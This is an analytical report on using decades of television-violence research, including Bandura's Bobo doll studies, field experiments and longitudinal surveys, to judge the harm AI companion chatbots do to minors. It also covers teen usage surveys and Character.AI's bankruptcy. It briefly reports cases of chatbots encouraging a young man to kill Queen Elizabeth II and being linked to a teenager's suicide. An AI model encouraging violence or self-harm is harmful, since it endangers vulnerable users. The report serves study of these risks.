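# Using television violence research to judge the harm AI companion chatbots do to minors

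## The question, the two kinds of exposure and the measures used

Since the 1950s, researchers have used experiments, surveys of schoolchildren and studies that followed viewers for years to test whether violent television makes children more aggressive. An advisory committee to the US Surgeon General reported on the evidence in 1972, and specialists still dispute how large the effect is. Companion chatbots raise a similar question. A companion chatbot is a conversational AI that someone uses as a friend, partner, confidant or role-play character, whether its developer built it for that purpose or as a general assistant such as ChatGPT. Direct research on how these systems affect minors, meaning people under 18, is recent, so anyone who has to judge the harm is tempted to borrow from the older and larger body of television research. In this report, transfer means using evidence about one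 exposure to predict the effects of another.

Suppose a 13-year-old spends an hour a day in violent role-play with a companion chatbot. The adolescent plays a gang enforcer, and the chatbot supplies the rivals, the victims and the next turn of the plot. Someone, perhaps a school psychologist or an expert witness, must predict the effects from research on television violence. That research is hard to apply here for two reasons. Television researchers studied viewers, but this adolescent is helping to write the story. They also mostly measured aggression, and the parents may be worried about something else.

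### Watching and conversing

Exposure means what a child has watched on television or discussed with a chatbot, and how much. Every household that tuned in to a western on broadcast television saw the same shootings, so researchers could rate a programme for violence once and apply the rating to every child who watched it. A viewer could look away or change the channel but could not alter the plot. Children often watched with a parent or sibling in the room, who might object, laugh or switch the set off.

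A chatbot generates each reply in response to what an individual user has typed. Two 13-year-olds who start chatting with the same character will soon be in different stories, and one may be far more violent than the other. The service may also keep the conversation and carry details from it into later ones. Rating this exposure requires reading the transcript.

Minors' use of AI is also mostly private. In the survey reported in Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), 78% of AI users aged 9 to 17 used it on their own phone, computer or tablet. About 17% of those who used chatbots had come across something they felt "wasn't OK" or wasn't meant for their age. Only a third of that group told a trusted adult the last time it happened.

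### How many minors use chatbots

*Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reported that 64% of Americans aged 13 to 17 use an AI chatbot. The figure comes from a survey of 1,458 teenagers in autumn 2025 by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation that takes no policy positions. A few months earlier, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a survey of 1,060 adolescents for Common Sense Media, had found that 72% had used an "AI companion". The two figures appear to conflict, since companions are only one kind of chatbot and should not have more users than chatbots as a whole.

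The wording of the questions accounts for much of this. Pew asked about chatbots "like ChatGPT, Copilot or Character.ai". Robb and Mann first showed respondents a definition, "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", and added that ChatGPT or Claude could count if someone used them as companions. The 72% includes anyone who had ever had even one such conversation. When Robb and Mann asked how adolescents use or view these companions, 46% chose "as a tool or program" and 33% chose at least one social purpose, such as friendship, emotional support or role-play. Some of the 72% were probably describing ordinary chatbot use.

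The two organisations' figures are much closer when the surveys ask what teens use chatbots for. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, drew on the same Pew survey and found that 12% had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. Robb and Mann also found 12% for emotional or mental health support. This agreement is more useful than either headline figure, particularly because Common Sense Media is involved in the policy debate. In *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), it backed legislation to ban these products for minors.

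The research organisation RAND reports a higher figure in *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). It found that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had turned to a chatbot for advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. This measure covers more than "emotional support", and the sample includes adults. The journal paper behind the figure, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), found that the odds of such use were 3.65 times as high at ages 18 to 21 as at ages 12 to 14. The share among minors must therefore be lower than 19.2%.

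| Source | Ages | Date of survey | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faverio and Sidoti | 13–17 | Sept–Oct 2025 | Any AI chatbot | 64% |
| Faverio and Sidoti | 13–17 | Sept–Oct 2025 | Character.AI | 9% |
| McClain and colleagues | 13–17 | Sept–Oct 2025 | Casual conversation | 16% |
| Robb and Mann | 13–17 | Apr–May 2025 | An AI companion, at least once | 72% |
| Robb and Mann | 13–17 | Apr–May 2025 | An AI companion, a few times a month or more | 52% |
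| Robb and Mann | 13–17 | Apr–May 2025 | An AI companion, daily | 13% |
| Robb and Mann | 13–17 | Apr–May 2025 | Role-play or imaginative scenarios | 12% |
| RAND | 12–21 | Nov 2025 | Mental health advice | 19.2% |
| Common Sense Media | 9–17 | Mar 2026 | Any AI chatbot, at least once | 67% |

The 13-year-old with the gang story belongs to a minority of unknown size. Faverio and Sidoti found that 24% of those aged 13 and 14 use some chatbot every day, mostly a general one. The 12% who role-play include those who do so at any frequency and in any kind of scenario, violent or not. Parents' reports are also an uncertain measure. About half of the parents in the Pew survey said their adolescent uses chatbots, while 64% of adolescents said they do. In the RAND survey, 63% of those who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot had told no one.

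### Character.AI in late 2026

Character.AI, where users create characters and publish them for others to talk to, was the only dedicated companion service among the six chatbots Pew asked about. The company has filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a US procedure that lets a firm keep trading while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (13 October 2026). Several families had sued it, claiming that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform.

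The November news was about the sale, not a second filing. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reported that the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to terms that would give a buyer the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them in minors' names. On 3 December, *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* (Dent, 2026) identified the buyer as Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company put the winning bid at over $32 million and said the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The court has yet to approve the sale, with a hearing due on 7 and 8 December, and the platform is still running.

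All this changes the case of the 13-year-old less than one might expect. Character.AI withdrew open-ended chat from users under 18 in 2025, so an adolescent who role-plays there today has probably given a false age. Robb and Mann called self-reported age checks on companion platforms ineffective. Adolescents can also do the same role-play elsewhere, including on general assistants, which far more of them use.

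### Which harm is in question

Aggression is behaviour intended to hurt another person, ranging from insults and shoving to criminal violence at the severe end. Researchers measure criminal violence separately, because a child who shoves a classmate does not necessarily go on to commit a violent crime. Television researchers mostly measured aggression, for example by counting blows in a playroom or asking classmates who starts fights.

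The main fears about chatbots differ from those about television violence. Common Sense Media's 2025 announcement lists mental health risks, dangerous advice, explicit sexual role-play and dependence on the technology. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, describes minors confiding in "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Another fear is that minors will withdraw from other people.

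Aggression is among these concerns. Robb and Mann begin with Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after forming an emotional attachment to a companion chatbot. They also describe a 19-year-old whom a chatbot encouraged to kill Queen Elizabeth II, and a 17-year-old who became isolated and had violent meltdowns. These individual cases illustrate what people fear, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

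A television study can therefore inform only part of the judgement. The psychologist may conclude from it that the 13-year-old is slightly more likely to shove or insult someone, but a small effect on aggression does not mean that the overall harm is small, because that conclusion does not cover self-harm, dependence or withdrawal. Television research applies relatively well to this case because the role-play is violent. If the adolescent had spent the hour in a romance with the chatbot, research on violent programmes would have been of very little use.

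### Reading the numbers

An effect size measures how strong a relation is, and three kinds appear often in this research. The simplest is the correlation, r, which runs from −1 through 0 (no relation) to 1. Researchers might survey 200 children, asking them how much violent television they watch and asking their teachers how often each child hits or insults others. Such a survey measures each child once, at one time. The researchers could then split the children into a heavier-viewing and a lighter-viewing half, and separately into a more and a less aggressive half. If r is 0, about 50 of the 100 heavier viewers will be in the more aggressive half. If r is 0.20, and both measures follow a bell curve, about 56 of the heavier viewers and 44 of the lighter viewers will be in that half. The difference is real, but it would be of little use for predicting which child will hit someone.

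A correlation also doesn't show what causes what. Aggressive children may choose violent programmes, in which case the outcome leads to the exposure (reverse causation). Or a third factor, such as a violent home, may produce both the viewing and the aggression (confounding). Chatbot surveys have the same weakness. Common Sense Media found in 2026 that 54% of the children and adolescents who use AI daily feel lonely at least some of the time, against 33% of those who use it less than once a month or never. AI use may isolate them, lonely children may seek it out, or a move to a new school may lead to both. Common Sense Media acknowledges that a single survey cannot settle this.

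If researchers have measured the suspected third factor, they can adjust for it. They usually report the result as a standardised coefficient, β. It gives the difference in the outcome, in standard deviations, that goes with one standard deviation more exposure when the other measured factors stay the same. (A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average.) With a single third factor the formula is short:

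$$\beta = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{1 - r_{xz}^2}$$

Suppose violent viewing and aggression correlate at 0.20, viewing and conflict at home at 0.40, and conflict and aggression at 0.30. After adjustment for conflict, the standardized coefficient for viewing is β = (0.20 − 0.40 × 0.30) / (1 − 0.40²), or about 0.10, half the raw correlation. If the two correlations with conflict had been 0.50 and 0.40, β would have been zero. A fairly ordinary third factor can therefore account for all of a correlation this size, and the adjustment doesn't correct for factors that nobody measured.

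A longitudinal study, which measures the same people at two or more times, helps mainly with reverse causation. For example, researchers might record chatbot use and loneliness in September and loneliness again in June, then compare adolescents who were equally lonely in September. If the heavier users are lonelier by June, their June loneliness cannot have caused their September use. Confounding is still possible, because a parental separation in August might explain both the heavier chatbot use and the greater loneliness.

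An experiment deals with both problems because the researcher assigns the exposure at random. Albert Bandura's Bobo doll experiments, in which children saw an adult attack an inflatable doll, are the famous example. Experimenters often report d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. If children who saw a violent film average 11 aggressive acts in a play session, children who saw a neutral film average 9, and the standard deviation is 5, then d is 0.40. The average child in the violent-film group is then more aggressive than about 66% of the other group. With groups of equal size, a d of 0.40 corresponds to an r of about 0.20, so a reader who compares a d from one study with an r from another can easily think the first effect is twice as strong when the two are the same.

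Experiments sacrifice realism. The exposure tends to last minutes, the outcome measured has to be mild, and no ethics board would let a researcher assign a 13-year-old to a year of violent role-play.

Suppose that a good television study gives a β of 0.10, and that the hour a day in the running case is two standard deviations above the average exposure. The adolescent's predicted aggression is then 0.2 standard deviations higher than that of a similar adolescent with average exposure, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. This prediction is an average over many such adolescents, and it depends on counting an hour of role-play as equal to an hour of viewing.

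## Reading the experiments on violent television

Experiments on violent television range from ten-minute sessions in a nursery-school playroom to studies that change what children watch at home for a year. Researchers have less control in experiments that are closer to children's ordinary lives.

### Bandura's inflatable doll

The most famous of these experiments used a live adult instead of television. In *Transmission of Aggression Through Imitation of Aggressive Models*, Bandura, Ross and Ross (1961) studied 36 boys and 36 girls from Stanford University's nursery school, aged about four on average. A third of the children made pictures while an adult across the room attacked a five-foot inflatable Bobo doll for most of ten minutes. The adult sat on the doll and punched its nose, hit it with a mallet, threw it in the air and kicked it, and said things like "Sock him in the nose". Another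 third saw an adult quietly assemble construction toys, and the rest saw no adult.

The experimenter then let each child start playing with some attractive toys and, after about two minutes, announced that they were for other children. This was meant to give every child some reason to be aggressive. Finally the child spent 20 minutes in another room with a smaller Bobo doll, a mallet, dart guns, crayons and a tea set, while observers behind a one-way mirror scored each five-second interval. These are the average scores, with boys and girls combined:

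| Behaviour scored | Saw aggressive adult | Saw quiet adult | Saw no adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the adult's physical attacks | 12.7 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Punching, slapping or pushing the doll | 13.4 | 10.1 | 13.7 |
| Other aggressive acts and remarks | 20.7 | 14.3 | 15.4 |

Children who had watched the attack copied it far more than the others did, but they were no more likely to punch the doll in the ordinary way. They showed reliably more aggression of other kinds than children who had seen the quiet adult, but the difference between them and children who had seen no adult could have been due to chance. The experiment therefore shows clearly that young children copy unusual acts, but it is much weaker evidence that watching such acts makes them more aggressive in general.

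In *Imitation of Film-Mediated Aggressive Models* (1963), the same three researchers divided 96 nursery-school children into four groups, which saw a live aggressive adult, a film of the adult, a cartoon-style film of a performer dressed as a cat, or no model. Average total aggression scores were 83, 92, 99 and 54 respectively. Children copied the cat's specific moves less than the live adult's, but those who saw the cat were at least as aggressive overall. This is better evidence than the 1961 scores that watching aggression loosens children's restraint in general, although most of the blows still landed on toys.

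In 1965 Bandura showed 66 children a short film with one of three endings, in which the attacker was rewarded, punished or left alone. Children who saw the punishment imitated the attacks less. When the experimenter then offered juice and stickers for each act they could reproduce, the difference disappeared. All the groups had learned the moves, and the ending had affected only whether they used them. A programme in which the villain goes to prison may therefore still teach the villain's methods. (Bandura built a theory of observational learning on results like this one.)

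### Objections to the laboratory

Jonathan Freedman, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, is a leading critic of this research. The Nation's *Screen Rage*, a review of his 2002 book, quotes his complaint that "Bobo dolls are designed to be hit". He argues that punching one is no more aggressive than kicking a football. But the 1961 scores show that all three groups punched the doll about equally, so its design cannot explain why mainly one group laid it on its side and hit it on the nose. Still, a doll can't be hurt, so Bandura's experiments measure the learning of aggressive acts rather than aggression itself.

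Freedman also suspects that children do what they think the researcher wants. The US Federal Trade Commission's *A Review of Research on the Impact of Violence in Entertainment Media* (2000) describes this explanation and another of his, that violent films simply excite children more than the quiet films shown to the comparison group. Both are plausible for the doll studies. In the 1961 test by Bandura and colleagues, the experimenter stayed in the room, and the children had just seen an adult batter a doll without anyone objecting. A four-year-old could reasonably take that as permission, even though the test was held away from the main nursery building and many children thought they had left the school grounds. The 1965 result also fits this explanation, since children adjusted their behaviour to what had happened to the attacker. A violent programme may convey permission at home too, so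 this process is not purely a product of the laboratory.

Experiments on teenagers and students mostly used a person instead of the doll. Participants could give that person an electric shock or a blast of noise, usually on a thin pretext such as marking the person's work. Anderson, Berkowitz and colleagues (2003), in *The Influence of Media Violence on Youth*, describe an experiment in which college men, provoked by another student and exposed to loud noise, gave him stronger shocks after a prizefight film than after a film of a track meet. The correlation was 0.75, which is very large for psychology. It probably reflects the experiment's conditions, with anger, noise and a ready means of retaliation all supplied within an hour, more than the effect of an evening's television.

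Anderson and colleagues defend laboratory measures of aggression on the ground that they correlate with one another and with more serious aggression outside the laboratory. This is a fair reply to anyone who says the measures capture nothing, since it shows that people who give strong shocks in a laboratory also tend to be aggressive elsewhere. But a film could make someone give stronger shocks for ten minutes without making that person more aggressive elsewhere. To test for that wider effect, researchers had to observe how children treated each other.

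### The hockey games

In Finland in 1985, Kaj Björkqvist showed five- and six-year-olds either a violent or a non-violent film. Two raters then watched the children play together, without knowing which film they had seen. The children who had seen the violent film hit and wrestled more (r = 0.36, according to Anderson and colleagues). The study measured aggression against real children, and the raters could not favour the hypothesis because they did not know who had seen the violent film.

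Wendy Josephson's 1987 experiment is the best known of this type. She assigned 396 boys aged seven to nine to watch either a violent police drama or an exciting film about motocross racing, then had them play floor hockey at school. Both films were lively, so excitement alone is a poor explanation for any difference between the groups. Observers who did not know which film a boy had seen counted shoves, trips, elbowing, hair-pulling and abusive names. In some games the referee carried a walkie-talkie like the ones in the violent film to serve as a reminder of it.

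The boys whose teachers had rated them more aggressive than average attacked others most after seeing the violent film and then the walkie-talkie. Anderson and colleagues put this effect at r = 0.25, about half a standard deviation. Josephson also reported signs that the film and the walkie-talkie may have reduced aggression in groups of mostly unaggressive boys. A reader who sees only "r = 0.25" could easily mistake it for the effect on boys in general.

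The 396 boys watched and played in groups of six, so there were only 66 groups. Boys in the same group affect each other's scores, because a boy who is shoved tends to shove back, and one bad-tempered player can raise the count for the whole game. This matters much more in the experiments that followed boys in institutions, which had larger groups and very few of them.

### Opposite results in institutions

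Seymour Feshbach and Robert Singer controlled the television viewing of about 400 boys in seven residential schools and boys' homes for six weeks. Some boys had to choose from a list of violent programmes and the others from a list of non-violent ones, and staff rated each boy's behaviour every day. Feshbach and Singer reported in 1971 that the boys on the non-violent list were more aggressive. Mueller (1976) presents this as support for the catharsis hypothesis, the idea that watching violence reduces aggressive feelings.

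Frustration explains the result at least as well as the idea that watching violence reduces aggression. Boys on the non-violent list had lost programmes they liked, and they protested so strongly about *Batman* that the researchers let them watch it. The staff who rated the boys knew which list each boy was on. Siano (1995) acknowledges in *Evidence Connecting Media Violence to Real Violence Is Weak* that the result also varied between institutions. Most of the difference in aggression came from the homes for boys, and little came from the private schools. It is hard to see why watching violence would reduce aggression mainly in the homes.

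Jacques-Philippe Leyens, Ross Parke and their colleagues found the reverse in 1975. At a Belgian home for delinquent boys, two cottages saw violent films on five consecutive nights while two others saw non-violent films. Each evening, observers recorded any hitting, choking, slapping and kicking. Boys in the violent-film cottages assaulted their cottage mates more. Anderson and colleagues estimate the effect at r = 0.38 for boys who were initially more aggressive and 0.14 for the others. Parke's team found a similar increase in physical and verbal attacks combined at a minimum-security institution for young offenders in the United States. Siano, a sceptic, replies that aggression rose in every group after the films and was back near its starting level within about a week. Both accounts can be true if aggression rose more in the violent-film cottages, but a rise that fades within about a week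 is weak evidence of lasting harm.

There is also a statistical problem. The Belgian researchers assigned cottages to films, and then analysed the boys as though each were an independent case. Boys who live together share staff, rules and quarrels. If *n* boys live in groups of *m*, and ρ (the intraclass correlation) is the share of the variation in aggression that lies between groups, the number of independent boys to which they are equivalent is

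$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If there are 80 boys in four cottages of 20 and ρ is 0.10, the effective number of boys is 80 / 2.9, or about 28. A difference that would be statistically significant with 80 boys may not be with 28. Comparing whole cottages is an even stricter test. There are six ways to choose two cottages out of four, so the two most violent cottages would be the two that saw violent films at least one time in six by chance. The published significance level for physical assaults was better than one in 40.

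Both results deserve less weight than the two sides in this dispute have given them. The cottage studies are somewhat better evidence, because both groups watched films supplied by the researchers, whereas Feshbach and Singer took favourite programmes away from one group and let the other keep them. The cottage studies are also relevant to the 13-year-old with the gang story, because they are among the few experiments that observed adolescents attacking one another. But the boys in them were delinquents living in institutions, and the effect was largest in those who were already aggressive.

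### Counting and pooling the results

Freedman found 87 laboratory experiments and judged that 37% supported the claim that media violence causes aggression, 22% gave mixed results and 41% did not support it. When he left out the experiments with the most doubtful measures of aggression, such as asking participants whether they would pop a balloon, the share supporting the claim fell to 28%. Only three of ten field experiments gave even slight support. The Nation notes that the Motion Picture Association of America, which represents film studios, commissioned his review. Freedman says the association had no say in his conclusions, which match what he had written before.

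His arithmetic deserves more scrutiny than his funding. In *Media Violence and Aggression*, Anderson and Bushman (2002) counted 124 laboratory samples with 7,305 participants, an average of 59 each. If the true effect is d = 0.40, an experiment comparing two groups of 30 will find a statistically significant difference only about one time in three. A 37% success rate among small experiments is therefore close to what a real, moderate effect would produce. With no effect, about one experiment in 40 would show a significant increase in aggression.

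Selective publication could narrow this gap. *Television violence and general disinhibitory effects on children's aggression* (Josephson, 1976), a master's thesis from a decade before the hockey study, is subtitled "three nonconfirmations". Results like these are easy to miss when they stay in a university library. But for unpublished failures alone to explain Freedman's 37%, researchers would have had to run something like 1,300 experiments and publish 87. That is hard to believe, although they would have needed far fewer if they tried several measures and reported the one that showed an effect.

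Wendy Wood, Frank Wong and Gregory Chachere took a more useful approach in a 1991 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies. They included only experiments in which children or adolescents watched either a violent film or a comparison film, and observers then coded their spontaneous behaviour with other people. This excluded experiments that measured aggression through shocks, noise blasts or questions about balloons. Those who watched the violent film were more aggressive in 16 of the 23 studies that could be compared, and the comparison group was more aggressive in the other seven. If the films made no difference, the violent-film group would still be more aggressive in at least 16 of 23 studies about 5% of the time.

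The average effect was d = 0.40 when every study counted equally and 0.27 when larger studies counted for more. Small studies had evidently found larger effects, which is a common sign of publication bias, so the lower figure is the safer one. At d = 0.27, the average child who has seen a violent film is more aggressive than about 61% of those who have not. The effect also tended to be larger in laboratories than elsewhere. For a prediction about ordinary behaviour soon after viewing, 0.27 is a better starting point than any of the famous single experiments, and it may still be a little high. (Estimates that also pool surveys answer a different question.)

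### Changing what children watch at home

Two trials tested what happens when children's usual viewing changes. Thomas Robinson and colleagues (2001) studied third- and fourth-graders, about nine years old, at two matched primary schools in San Jose, California. One school, chosen at random, taught 18 lessons over six months on cutting down television, videos and video games. Children tried ten days without any of them, then aimed for a budget of seven hours a week. By April, classmates' ratings of these children's aggression had fallen by 2.4 percentage points relative to the other school (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.6). Playground observers also counted one fewer verbally aggressive act per child every ten minutes. Physical aggression on the playground and parents' reports moved in the same direction, but those differences could have been due to chance.

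The trial measured real behaviour over most of a school year. But the children cut back on all screen time, so the trial can't show whether they improved because they saw less violence or because they spent less time in front of a screen and more doing something else. It also had only one school in each group, so a new playground supervisor or a few troublesome pupils leaving could produce the same result, and no analysis of individual children can rule that out.

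Dimitri Christakis and colleagues (2013) tried to change what children watched without trying to reduce their viewing time. They randomly assigned 565 individual families with children aged three to five either to a programme that helped parents replace violent shows with educational and prosocial ones (shows that model sharing, helping and settling disputes) or to a programme about nutrition. After six months, children in the viewing programme scored 2.11 points better than those in the nutrition programme on a questionnaire about social behaviour (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 3.44). They scored 0.68 points better on the part covering anger and aggression, with an interval of 0.06 to 1.30 that only just excludes zero.

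Random assignment of individual families avoids the problem of the two schools. However, the parents filled in the questionnaires knowing they had spent months improving their child's viewing, so some of the gain could be in their opinion of their children. The children also saw both less hitting and more helping, and the increase in helping might explain the whole gain.

Robinson's result would support the 13-year-old's parents in reducing time with the chatbot, while Christakis's would support spending the same hour on different stories. Neither trial included adolescents or tested conversation, so randomised trials of chatbots are needed to find out whether either result applies to adolescents using them.

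### What random assignment has settled

Watching violence can cause children to behave more aggressively soon afterwards. The Finnish playroom, the hockey games and the pooled studies of free play support this conclusion because they measured aggression against real people, and several of the observers did not know what each child had watched. The doll studies alone would not justify it. The aggression is mostly shoving, hitting in play and insults, and the average increase is modest. Children who are already aggressive may react more strongly, but the evidence for this rests partly on comparisons within subgroups, and researchers can usually find an effect in some subgroup even when the whole sample shows none.

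Severity and duration are much less certain. In the National Research Council's *Workshop on Television and Violent Behavior* (1982), the psychologist Thomas Cook said that none of the studies dealt well with criminal violence as distinct from other aggression. He also questioned the usual defence of the research, that experiments and surveys agree despite having different weaknesses. Agreement is persuasive only if the biases are in different directions, and he saw reasons to think that they are mostly in the same direction. He read the evidence as suggesting a slight general effect, plus some clear but isolated cases of imitated violence.

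Anderson and colleagues answer that a small, brief effect still matters when millions of people are watching at any moment, and that the effects of repeated exposure probably build up through learning. The first point is sound for a whole population but adds little to a judgement about one adolescent. The second may well be right, but showing a film once cannot test it, and the effect in the cottages faded over a week, which gives some reason for doubt. To find out whether effects accumulate, researchers have to follow the same viewers for years without deciding what they watch.

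## Reading the long-term studies of viewers

Confounding and reverse causation are hard to rule out without random assignment. The Surgeon General's advisory committee faced this problem with the early surveys. In *Television and Growing Up* (1971), it described a "modest association" between violent viewing and aggression in some children but called the evidence "not conclusive" because some of the data also fitted other explanations.

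### What a long-term study has to measure

To support a claim about causes, researchers need to know how aggressive each child already was around the time of the viewing. They also need to know about the family, including its income, how the parents punish and whether they hit each other. And they have to test both directions. The usual method is to fit two equations to the same children:

$$A_2 = aV_1 + bA_1 + cF + e_1$$

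$$V_2 = dA_1 + fV_1 + gF + e_2$$

*A* is aggression, *V* is violent viewing, *F* is family background, *e* is what the equation leaves unexplained, and the numbers mark the earlier and later measurements. The coefficient *a* measures the association between early viewing and later aggression among children who started out equally aggressive in similar families. The coefficient *d* measures the association between early aggression and later viewing.

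The influence between violent media and aggression can run in both directions. Dou and Zhang (2025), in *Longitudinal reciprocal relationship between media violence exposure and aggression*, surveyed 259 Chinese junior high school pupils three times in a year. Exposure to violence in all media predicted later aggression, and aggression predicted later exposure. In a case like this, the raw correlation overstates the media's effect on aggression, but part of it may still be due to that effect.

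Researchers can also adjust for too much. If heavy viewing lowers a child's marks, and poor marks lead to trouble, then adjusting for marks hides part of the harm. Robertson, McAnally and Hancox (2013), in *Childhood and Adolescent Television Viewing and Antisocial Behavior in Early Adulthood*, make this criticism of some earlier researchers, who adjusted for school achievement instead of IQ.

### Classmates' ratings in Columbia County

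In 1960 Leonard Eron and his colleagues began studying 856 eight-year-olds in Columbia County, New York. They measured aggression mainly by asking classmates questions such as "Who pushes and shoves other kids?" Ten years later they asked again. Among the 184 boys in the follow-up, violent viewing at age eight correlated at 0.31 with aggression after high school. The correlation stayed above 0.25 after adjustment for early aggression, IQ, social class, and the parents' aggression, punishment and warmth, according to a review by Anderson and colleagues, who included Eron's collaborator Rowell Huesmann. Aggression at eight did not predict violent viewing at 18. Among girls, viewing and aggression were unrelated.

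People still cite this study because its design has everything a long-term study should have. But the sample of 184 boys is small, and the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.31 runs from about 0.17 to 0.44. The boys' viewing at eight was also more closely related to their aggression ten years later (0.31) than to their aggression at the time (0.21). A delayed effect or chance could produce that pattern.

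Robertson and colleagues note that critics have questioned the peer ratings. Classmates rated the boys on lying to get others into trouble as well as on shoving. By the follow-up the participants had left school, so former classmates must have relied partly on memory, and a boy with a reputation as a bully at 12 may have kept it at 18. One strength of the ratings is that classmates had little idea what a boy had watched at home ten years earlier, so they could hardly have adjusted their answers to fit the theory.

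### The network's own study

The television network NBC ran its own study, which Ronald Milavsky and colleagues published in 1982. They surveyed children aged 7 to 16 in two Midwestern cities up to five times between 1970 and 1973. Viewing and aggression measured at the same time correlated at 0.13 to 0.23 for boys and 0.21 to 0.37 for girls, similar to the correlations in other surveys.

The relation between violent television and aggression nearly disappeared when Milavsky's team tested whether viewing predicted later aggression, after adjusting for earlier aggression. The team tested 15 intervals, from five months to three years. For primary-school boys, 12 of the 15 coefficients were positive, but only two were statistically significant. For girls, ten were positive and three significant. For teenage boys, six of eight were positive and one significant. Adjusting for social class weakened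 the significant coefficients further, and the team concluded that its data did not support the idea that violent television causes aggression.

Huesmann and his colleagues replied that most of the coefficients were at least positive. If the 15 coefficients were independent and each equally likely to be positive or negative, 12 or more would be positive about 2% of the time, and 10 or more about 15% of the time. But the intervals overlap and involve the same children, so one chance association could turn up in many of them, which makes the count weaker support than it looks.

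A more serious complaint is that NBC's researchers dropped a quarter of the boys and 16% of the girls for reporting their viewing unreliably. These children tended to be more aggressive and to watch more violence. Excluding them is defensible, because unreliable reports would also make a real effect harder to detect, but it means the study is least informative about the children of most concern. The remaining data are compatible with a small effect or none, and are hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.31.

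### Interviews after 15 years

Huesmann's team began another study in the late 1970s with children aged 6 to 10. About 15 years later, they interviewed 329 of the American participants for *Longitudinal relations between children's exposure to TV violence* (Huesmann, Moise-Titus and colleagues, 2003). Childhood viewing of violence correlated with adult aggression at 0.21 for men and 0.19 for women. The correlations with physical aggression alone were 0.17 and 0.15. Among men who had frequently watched violence as children, 42% had pushed, grabbed or shoved their wives, compared with 22% of other men. Among women who had frequently watched it, 17% had shoved, punched, beaten or choked someone who angered them, compared with 4% of other women.

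Early aggression did not lead children to watch more violence later, although Huesmann and Eron had concluded in 1986, from data on children in five countries, that viewing and aggression each increase the other. The association between viewing and aggression remained after the team adjusted for parents' education and the children's school achievement, neither of which measures violence at home.

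The results for the two sexes are inconsistent. In the 1960 study, viewing predicted aggression only in boys. In the first three years of the later study, it predicted aggression in American girls, but in boys only when they also identified strongly with aggressive characters. After 15 years, it predicted aggression in both men and women. Researchers have offered reasons for each pattern, but with samples of 150 to 180 people, chance would produce differences like these even if the effect were small and the same for everyone. The results also varied by country: preliminary follow-ups found the association for both sexes in Finland, for men in Israel, and for neither sex in Poland.

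### Hours of television and later violence

Two well-known studies recorded how long people watched, not what they saw. Johnson, Cohen and colleagues (2002), in *Television viewing and aggressive behavior during adolescence and adulthood*, followed 707 people for 17 years. Viewing time at age 14 correlated at 0.17 with assaults or fights causing injury at 16 or 22. McClamrock (2002), in *Is It TV That's Bad*, gives the rates as about 6% for those who had watched less than an hour a day, 18% for one to three hours and 25% for more than three. (Scientific American has 22.5% for the middle group, apparently because it counted aggressive acts of any kind.)

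McClamrock, a philosopher of science, objects that only about 12% of the sample watched less than an hour a day, and that such homes probably have unusually involved parents. Twelve percent of 707 is about 85 people, so the 6% is about five people. Chance alone is still a poor explanation, because the upper end of the 95% interval around five in 85 is only about 13%. The kind of home is a better explanation, but McClamrock doesn't mention that Johnson's team adjusted for previous aggression, childhood neglect, family income, neighbourhood violence, parental education and psychiatric disorders. Those adjustments are good, although they don't include everyday supervision. Robertson and colleagues say that the study lacked data on early antisocial behaviour, which would be consistent with the adjustments if "previous" aggression meant aggression in adolescence.

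Robertson's own study had better early measures. It followed 1,037 people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973, and at least 90% of them took part in nearly every round. Parents reported weekday viewing at ages 5, 7, 9 and 11, and the participants reported their own at 13 and 15. Interviewers rated temperament at age 3, and parents and teachers rated antisocial behaviour at age 5. The team then searched court records up to age 26. The table gives odds ratios for each extra hour of weekday viewing. The odds are the chance of something happening divided by the chance of its not happening, and an odds ratio of 1.27 means that they are 27% higher.

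| Outcome | Share of cohort | Adjusted for sex only | Adjusted for sex, class, IQ, early behaviour and parental control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any criminal conviction by 26 | 17% | 1.55 | 1.27 (1.00 to 1.61) |
| Violent conviction by 26 | 12% | 1.34 | 1.25 (0.95 to 1.66) |
| Antisocial personality disorder at 21 or 26 | 6% | 1.70 | 1.61 (1.10 to 2.36) |

The association with violent convictions stopped being statistically significant after adjustment. However, the adjusted ratio for violent convictions was almost the same as the ratio for all convictions (1.25 and 1.27), and its confidence interval was wider because fewer people had violent convictions. Robertson and colleagues take the loss of significance as a sign that the process is more complicated than violence on screen leading to violence in life, but these results hardly support that interpretation.

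A better reason for caution about violent content is that the researchers did not record which programmes people watched. Heavy viewing in this cohort also went with poorer education, unemployment and weaker ties to parents and friends, so the harm may have come from the time lost to television. The study supports a claim about heavy viewing, but it provides very little evidence on whether an hour of violent television does more harm than a non-violent hour.

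### Serious violence among American adolescents

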